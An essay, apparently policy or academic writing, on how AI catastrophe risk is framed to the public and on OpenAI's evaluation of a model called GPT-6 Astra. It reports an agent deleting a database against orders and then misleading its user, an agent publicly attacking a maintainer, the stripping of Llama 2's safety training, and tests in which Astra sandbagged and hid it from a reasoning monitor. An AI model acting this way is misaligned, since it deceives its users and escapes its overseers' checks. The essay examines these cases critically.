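In May 2026, 65 percent of American adults said they had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Among employed adults, 38 percent use chatbots at work (Pew Research Center 2026). People who warn of an AI catastrophe can therefore appeal to experiences that most of their listeners share. Speakers in cyber security use such experiences to win cooperation and make disaster believable, but people who warn about AI have much less to gain from either.

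### What governments and companies ask of users

Much of the advice to ordinary people concerns fraud. Criminals can imitate a voice from a short recording, then phone the speaker's parents and ask for money. In December 2024 the FBI recommended that families agree on a secret word to check a caller's identity. Criminals also use deepfakes, realistic AI imitations of real people, in video calls. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a call with deepfakes of colleagues.

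A secret word protects a family's savings whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. The European Union has also made AI companies partly responsible for protecting people. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that a machine can recognize it as artificial. Companies have until December 2 to comply for systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026).

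Employers commonly tell staff which AI tools they may use, what information to keep out of them, and when a person has to check the result. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required firms that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy".

The EU weakened this AI literacy duty in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to make AI literacy voluntary, while the European Parliament wanted a more prescriptive text. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the compromise as a binding "obligation of means", so firms must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. The change took effect on July 27, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

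*AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains the new wording. Firms must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others, such as contractors, who work with AI on their behalf. They don't have to use a standard course, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. But the regulator warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

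The legal definition of AI literacy includes awareness of the "possible harm" AI can cause, so a course could cover loss of control. But the regulator suggests covering the basics of AI, its general opportunities and risks, and the particular system a firm uses. A hospital clerk who takes such a course may learn to notice when a program invents a diagnosis, but she won't learn how to stop a superhuman AI.

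Some AI companies check who their customers are before unlocking powerful features. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced identity checks for people who wanted to use its models for advanced cyber security work, because the skills needed to repair a flaw also help to exploit it. These checks are more closely related to catastrophe, since Chan and colleagues list cyberattacks among the harms of an intelligence explosion.

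Firms are mainly responsible for reporting incidents. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that providers of some high-risk systems must report serious incidents directly to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act defines serious incidents to include deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a report could reveal an early stage of a larger disaster.

| Request | Who has to act | Harm it addresses | Bearing on extinction or loss of control |
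|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a secret word | Families | Fraud | None |
| Mark artificial content | AI providers | Deception | Little |
| Follow workplace rules | Employees | Leaks and errors | Little |
| Support AI literacy | Firms that provide or use AI | Uninformed use | Little |
| Prove identity for cyber features | Customers | Cyberattacks | Some, through misuse |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Deaths, damage and violations of rights | Some, as early warning |

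Speakers who warn of extinction or loss of control have almost nothing to ask of people as users. Users can update their laptops, but they can't correct the aims of a model that runs in a company's data centre. If they cancel a subscription, the company loses only $20 a month from each of them. They have more influence as voters. Yoshua Bengio told the British magazine New Humanist that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic AI risk. But he wants the public's political support, which every securitizing actor wants from an audience, and people can give it without changing how they use AI.

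### The argument from direct experience

Everyday experience may also make a threat harder to believe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as people in many fields. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, calls it "low" when companies sell it to the public and "high" when states develop it for war and intelligence.

Max relies on construal-level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant things abstractly and about near things in concrete detail. Something can be distant because it is far away in time or space, involves unfamiliar people, or is only hypothetical. Researchers who work with a commercial model every day know what it can do and where it fails, so they can compare any official claim that it threatens civilization with what they have seen. Hardly anyone has used a rival state's military AI, so few people dispute a frightening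 description of it.

He thinks three things could overcome the resistance to securitizing commercial AI. The technology could come closer to what the warnings describe. Governments could make the work secret, so that fewer people have direct experience of it. Rivalry between states could make audiences more willing to accept that a technology is a threat.

Max offers no data and calls for empirical tests. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the alarm of some researchers who know the newest models well. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

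Catastrophe claims also don't fit neatly into Max's two categories. The superhuman AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear is as hypothetical as any secret weapon, but it could come from a company whose chatbot people use to plan dinner. A listener may judge the future system by the chatbot she knows or think of it as something entirely different.

### Are people who use AI less worried?

Surveys appear at first to support Max. In 2025, Gallup's *AI* found Americans evenly divided between seeing AI as just the latest in a long line of advances that people would learn to use and seeing it as very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Of daily generative AI users, 71 percent chose the first description, compared with 35 percent of those who never used it. YouGov (2025) likewise found that only 27 percent of weekly users expected AI to affect society negatively, compared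 with 47 percent of all Americans.

But people may choose to use AI because they already feel comfortable with it. In Gallup's survey, 64 percent planned to resist using it in their own lives for as long as possible. Politics may also influence both use and concern. YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18 percent of very liberal Americans. The share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. So regular users may worry less partly because they are more likely to be conservative.

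Concern about AI rose as chatbots spread, which suggests that using AI is not enough to calm people. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026. In one year, the share of respondents who used AI for research had grown from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had grown from 44 to 55 percent. Adults under 30, the heaviest users in Gallup's survey, had also become more worried. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found for the first time that a majority of them, 55 percent, were more concerned than excited about AI.

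These trends don't show that using AI makes people more afraid, because the news could be alarming everyone even if chatbots slightly reassure each new user. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Most of these questions concern harm in general, and someone can expect AI to destroy jobs without expecting it to kill anyone. In March 2026, YouGov asked a more relevant question, about the possibility that a technology would end the human race. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, about the same as the 41 percent of all Americans. The question didn't single out AI, and many of these people may never have worked on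 it. Still, if familiarity with technology greatly reduced such fears, fewer of them should have been concerned.

By late September, 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Widespread use of AI had evidently not made the danger unbelievable. But believing in a danger doesn't necessarily make people treat it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent of all the voters listed AI among their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not. They may doubt that politicians can prevent it, or they may not fully believe the answer they gave the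 pollster.

### Which catastrophes everyday experience makes believable

Daily use of chatbots makes some catastrophes easier to imagine than others. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39 percent of users said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers, and 22 percent said they had felt manipulated. A user who has noticed her own dependence may find Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment scenario plausible, because it also begins with people handing tasks to AI. Her experience gives her less reason to expect a sudden takeover.

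Scams make it easier to believe in catastrophes that people cause with AI. People whose relatives have received calls from cloned voices know that criminals use the technology. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 percent worried more about the agents. Personal experience of scams may not explain the difference, since people have also had far longer to learn about human malice.

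The most common complaint about chatbots could be used to argue for or against AI catastrophe claims. When Anthropic surveyed 80,508 users of its chatbot Claude, their most common concern was unreliable or invented answers, cited by 26.7 percent according to heise online's *AI Use*. A program that makes simple mistakes, such as miscounting wedding guests, seems unlikely to outwit humanity. But a speaker can also ask listeners to imagine the same program making mistakes while running a power grid.

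AI agents may give users experiences that more closely resemble a loss of control. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his database after he told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The agent exceeded its instructions and misled its user, as AI systems do in many catastrophe scenarios. But Lemkin recovered the data and could have stopped using the agent, so his story is weak evidence that people could lose control permanently.

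### Partner, liability or threat: three hard cases

In 2023, engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into a chatbot, and the company then banned such tools from its devices. An employee who follows the ban is a partner in protecting the firm, and one who ignores it is a liability. Ignoring it hardly makes her a threat to the public, unless the secret is something like the design of a weapon. Her mistake also has no obvious connection to extinction, because pasted text doesn't make a chatbot attack anyone in the way that a careless click can infect a network. The EU's AI literacy duty makes her employer responsible for preparing her, whereas responsibilization would leave that to her.

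*An AI agent approaches an open-source maintainer.* Anyone can inspect and reuse open-source software, and a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him. An agent trying to spread beyond its makers' control might also submit code to open-source projects, in order to plant malicious code in programs that thousands of companies run.

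Here an ordinary person can do something about loss of control. A software maintainer is a valuable partner when checking code carefully, but a liability when too tired to do so. In one attack that exploited such tiredness, someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and then hid a back door in it. A Microsoft engineer discovered the back door in March 2024 after noticing that logins took half a second too long. An AI agent could befriend hundreds of maintainers at once. But asking volunteers to be more vigilant would make them responsible for work that the companies profiting from their software could pay someone to do.

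*Someone releases a modified open model.* Anyone can download and alter an open model. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A person who publishes such a model may only want it to write violent fiction, but a stranger could use it to plan an attack, and nobody can recall the copies. The publisher fits the role of threat better than the owner of an infected computer, because she knows what she has released. The danger depends mostly on the abilities of the original model, which its developer chose to make available.

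European rules treat her more leniently than this role suggests. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

### A few developers or millions of users

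These cases are exceptions if the main danger comes from the most advanced models. In 2003 the Bush administration could tell each American to secure her own part of cyberspace because the network consisted of millions of privately owned machines, but no user owns part of an advanced AI model. In a 2024 article in *Science* that New Humanist quotes, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wanted the most urgent scrutiny for "the few most powerful systems", trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. If one of those systems escaped because its developer had misjudged the system's aims, better habits among users would not have prevented the escape.

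This is a strong reason to think that everyday security practices carry over poorly to claims about loss of control, though they carry over better to claims about misuse. If a model could help someone make a deadly virus, its safety would depend partly on who used it and for what. Ordinary users would then matter again, though more often as possible threats than as partners. An identity check, for example, puts every customer under suspicion, much like the licence for computer owners that FBI officials suggested in 2007.

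Such suspicion falls mostly on harmless people. Suppose a million people apply to use a powerful cyber feature and 100 of them plan a serious attack. If a check stops 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly rejects 1 percent of everyone else, it stops 90 attackers, misses 10, and turns away about 10,000 honest applicants. A company might accept this if each attack could kill thousands of people, but not if the likely harm were a stolen password. The rejected applicants would probably include security workers who needed the feature to protect a hospital or a power company.

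## Technification in the AI risk debate

Technification, as Hansen and Nissenbaum use the term, happens when people leave a decision to experts because they mistake it for a purely technical one. For example, an AI company that checks its customers' identities has already decided that a feature is dangerous, and that the danger justifies turning some honest people away. Judging the danger takes technical knowledge, but engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk and inconvenience other people should bear.

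### Who speaks as an expert

The heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, are the best-known speakers on AI risk, and their companies' researchers run most of the tests. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, check some of the results. The UK government reports that the institute spent two years testing AI in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology, and found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

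These experts turn their judgments into rules and reports of four main kinds:

| Instrument | What it is | A choice about aims it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards | How much harm counts as too much |
| System card | A company's published report on a model's tests and safeguards | Which results the public sees |
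| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use | What "safe enough" means |
| Audit | An outsider's check on whether a company meets a standard | Who writes the standard |

The argument for technification applies to threats that are hypothetical, partly secret and hard to understand. A loss of control over superhuman AI is all three, and even the companies can't fully explain how their models reach an answer. If the argument is right, people will believe the experts, assume that the experts' aims are neutral, and let them choose between competing aims. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, are a good test case because the company published much of its reasoning.

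### How OpenAI defined "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own rulebook for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". In cyber security, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

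- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems (systems with strong defences) and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI tracks a danger this closely only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company's rules include two marks of hypersecuritization, near-instant speed and the lack of a precedent.

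These criteria affect which dangers get attention. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet them. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service. Manipulation is one of the slow harms in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, so anyone convinced by that account would have reason to object to the removal.

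*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an online forum, called the High threshold for cyber security vague and said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. It also objected that it was unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards against misuse.

### How OpenAI measured Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By September 1 it had decided that Astra met the definition of that level.

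OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence, most of which came from the company's own staff. One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI warned that the model might have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

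OpenAI also had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system while experts watched but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra try the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names because attackers might still be able to use the flaws.

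An outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The two sets of results can both be right, since the targets differed and OpenAI may have given Astra more time. Whether Astra is Critical then depends on which systems count as hardened and how many count as "many". OpenAI chose the more alarming answer. That is reasonable if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, but whether it is worse is a value judgment.

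The reassuring results are less reliable than the alarming ones, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitoring program that read the model's written reasoning detected this in fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This makes it harder to trust the finding that Astra falls short of the Critical level in biology, though it casts no doubt on the successful browser attack. OpenAI also acknowledged that some of the biology pass marks, which it based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, were difficult to set.

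### Who could check the decision, and what followed

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, though a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it.

Outside organizations checked parts of the work. Four private companies tried to get around Astra's safeguards, and none succeeded in a way that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether people could still monitor the model's reasoning and found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring. But the institute had little time, could not finish testing Astra as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring worked overall. OpenAI's leaders used a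 full report on the safeguards, but the public can read only a summary because the full version could help attackers.

In 2025 OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's caution to both Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face, which had not involved Astra. The company restarted a large training run on August 28.

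On September 1, OpenAI designated the model Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It published the system card and released the model two days later. By then, there was little left for the promised halt to stop. This order is defensible, because stopping work would achieve nothing if good safeguards already existed. But people outside the company had only 25 days' warning that a model might reach the Critical level, and they learned that it had done so when OpenAI had already decided to release it.

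OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The choice of whom to admit matters because, in OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for a demonstration attack under the normal safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cyber security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

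### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Tests can measure how often Astra refuses a dangerous request. In one set of attempts to trick it, for example, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But whether 91.5 percent is enough, even together with the other safeguards, can't be settled by testing, because it depends on how bad a successful attack would be, how much defenders gain from the model, and who would suffer if the company were wrong.

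The decision also involved a trade-off between two kinds of safety, because OpenAI found that Astra respected security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. OpenAI released Astra and promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond an unspecified limit. Someone who trusts the tests of Astra's behaviour might make the same choice, but someone who thinks a model could behave well only because it recognizes a test might prefer a worse-behaved model whose reasoning people can read.

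OpenAI presented a decision about acceptable risk as the result of a safety evaluation, and it gave the people who would bear the risk no part in that decision. This was technification by the test of whether outsiders can challenge an aim and change the result, although OpenAI did not tell the public to stay out of these questions and disclosed more than a sales announcement required.

### The company as maker, seller and witness

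Cyber security firms also profit from worry, but mostly by selling protection against other people's attacks. OpenAI built Astra, warned the public about it, sells it, and produced most of the evidence about its dangers and safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do the same with their own models.

These roles create incentives both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. A company that calls its model dangerously capable also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, and any strict rules that follow may burden smaller rivals more. But extra testing delays sales, which gives the company a reason to reassure. A reader who knows only that the company is biased can't tell whether its claims overstate or understate the danger.

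The Critical label brought delays and restrictions, and OpenAI published several facts that weakened its own case, including Irregular's results and the decline in monitoring. Because these went against the company's interests, they are reasons to believe its measurements. They are weaker reasons to trust its judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable, because OpenAI earns money from the release, whereas a hospital could lose its files to an attacker without sharing in that income.

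The company can also rewrite its rules. According to Fortune, OpenAI had once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The 2025 version lets it lower its safeguards for a Critical model if a rival releases a comparable one without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. OpenAI defended Astra's release by citing its safeguards and not a competitor, but the clause still lets the least careful company influence how careful the others are.

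Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem, since they usually depend on the companies for access. METR's report on the July attack shows that they can still embarrass those companies, but a company could choose a less critical evaluator next time.

### Objections to rule by AI risk experts

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a narrow set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", dominates the study of existential risk. They find three beliefs in it. Transhumanists see value in developing beyond the present human form. Total utilitarians want to maximize the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. Strong longtermists hold that, in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run.

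A definition can reflect these values. In the tradition Cremer and Kemp criticize, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to achieve humanity's potential. Extinction in a nuclear war would count, but so would a billion years of peaceful and equitable life without major technological progress. Someone who reads "existential risk" in a policy report may not realize that it covers both.

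Cremer and Kemp think few people share this outlook. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In 2007, 90 percent of 760 respondents from a transhumanist association were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can still be right, but they object to giving a small group with rich donors privileged influence over everybody's future. They want public deliberation, and they want the study of extinction kept separate from judgments about how bad it would be.

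The objection is that experts' aims are not neutral. It is weaker against most of the AI warnings of 2026, because people of almost any moral outlook think it would be terrible if everyone alive died. OpenAI's definition of severe harm likewise mentions injury, death and money, but not a posthuman future. The objection is stronger when experts decide how long to delay a technology that might cure diseases but might also kill everyone. Someone who counts trillions of possible future lives could reach a very different answer from someone thinking mainly of her sick child.

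Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a related criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that community-building and knowledge production in AI safety reinforce each other. A student might discover AI safety on a forum, win a prize judged by people she read there, and then take a job evaluating models. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organizations bring shared moral convictions as well as technical skills.

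If a company researcher, an independent evaluator and a government adviser all learned to think about AI risk in the same place, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views separately. But most scientific fields have forums, prizes and shared convictions, and a common culture does not make a measurement wrong. Anyone with the right equipment could repeat the test of whether Astra can break into a particular browser. A shared culture is a more serious problem for forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check in the same way.

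### Open politics around AI risk

People have argued about AI in public throughout 2026, despite the experts' influence. Experts also disagree with each other, which weakens the second step of the argument for technification, in which people believe whoever seems to know. Academic researchers doubt an intelligence explosion more than company employees do, and Amodei rejects the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. As in the dispute over cyber war, a citizen can't simply defer to the experts. She may give up and ignore the subject, though, which would still leave the experts in charge.

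The AI company employees' open letter of July 2026 weakens the last step, in which choices about aims are no longer publicly debated. The signers had the technical authority to claim that AI companies should manage the pace of research themselves, but they asked the US government to act instead. Their request was partly technical, since it concerned tools for pacing development, but whether to use those tools would be a political decision.

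State legislators have also taken up questions that companies used to answer alone. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 500 hospital patients would be well above California's threshold but below OpenAI's. Neither threshold comes from a measurement, but California voters can remove the legislators who set the state's.

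In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after a loud public argument among companies, scientists and members of Congress. California's later act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, another law on advanced AI, takes effect in January 2027.

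Such laws reopen the debate less than they appear to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets California's act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Legislators can thus require a company to have rules while letting it decide most of their content.

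In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the July attack (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). Such an investigation could weaken the first step of the argument by making secret evidence public. Senators could also ask why OpenAI was running such tests at all, a question that an evaluator hired to study the agents' behaviour might consider outside her task.

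On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in each company. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump's signature made AI risk a prominent political issue, but the accord assigns the work to managers and auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court. If it satisfies the public, it will strengthen technification by making further debate seem unnecessary.

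### Would risk management reopen the debate?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI, and military AI in particular, should meet the standards engineers apply to other dangerous systems. They reject talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks, which they believe AI companies use to weaken those standards. They also object that the companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering without keeping their meaning.

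Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr separated the size of a risk from the amount of risk a society will tolerate. He thought that in a democracy technologists should only calculate the size of a risk, and that putting them in charge of how much to tolerate was a sign of autocracy. He did not strictly follow his own rule, since he also recommended a limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed.

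The political scientist Olaf Corry had earlier described a similar change in how people talk about a danger, which he called "riskification". Securitizing actors call for defence against a threat, while people who riskify an issue look at the conditions that make harm possible and propose lasting precautions. For AI, that could mean routine inspections and insurance instead of emergency powers.

Risk management would remove the tone of emergency, but so would technification. Whether risk management amounts to technification or moves toward desecuritization depends on who sets the tolerable level of risk. OpenAI's framework is already a form of risk management, with threat models, tests and a judgment about remaining risk, and the company makes every decision in it. Under the EU's code of practice, companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. If governments copied these arrangements,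 they would be technifying AI risk. Khlaaf and Myers West's version of risk management would come closer to desecuritization, because they want democratic deliberation to determine how much harm is acceptable.

Starr's limit would be hard to apply to extinction. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent within a decade, which is about 1 percent a year, or a hundred times Starr's limit. But his figure is a personal estimate, whereas nuclear engineers can draw on the failure rates of pumps and valves. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million a year would conclude that AI is a hundred times safer than the limit requires.

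Even if everyone agreed on a figure, a moral question would remain. Suppose one technology kills 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people every year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Both expose each person to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, which is exactly Starr's limit. Most people would probably consider the second worse, because nobody would be left to recover. Engineers cannot determine by testing a model how much worse it is, or how much money or progress people should give up to avoid it.

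### Measurement by experts, aims set in public

Defenders of expert authority can reply that lay people would make worse decisions. A citizens' assembly can't find out whether Astra can break into a browser, and a parliament that debated for a year would be judging a model that companies had already replaced. Voters may also want less caution than experts do. President Trump, for example, rejected Amodei's call to slow down, so more political control doesn't necessarily make AI safer.

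The reply is correct about measurement. Someone without technical training who overruled Irregular's results would be wrong about what Astra can do. But it doesn't apply to deciding how many deaths are too many or who should get access to Astra's cyber features. Speed is a reason to make those decisions before a model exists, as governments do when they set limits for a pollutant before anyone applies to build a factory.

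British law on embryo research shows how this can work. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament debated the proposal and made it law in 1990. Scientists still decide how to do their experiments, but they need a licence from a regulator, and the law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing that regulator.

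A legislature could similarly define severe harm from AI and say how sure a company must be of avoiding it. Evaluators could have a legal right to test models and publish their findings without the company's permission. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could publish its votes and dissents, as the Bank of England's rate-setters do, so the public would know when a vote was close. Security researchers could appeal to someone outside the company if it refuses them access.

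Anyone can check the 14-day rule by counting days, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce for AI. Only specialists can judge whether a model threatens "many hardened real-world critical systems", and even the tests by OpenAI and Irregular left room for different answers. Legislators who wrote a threshold in those terms would still depend on experts to tell them when a model had crossed it.
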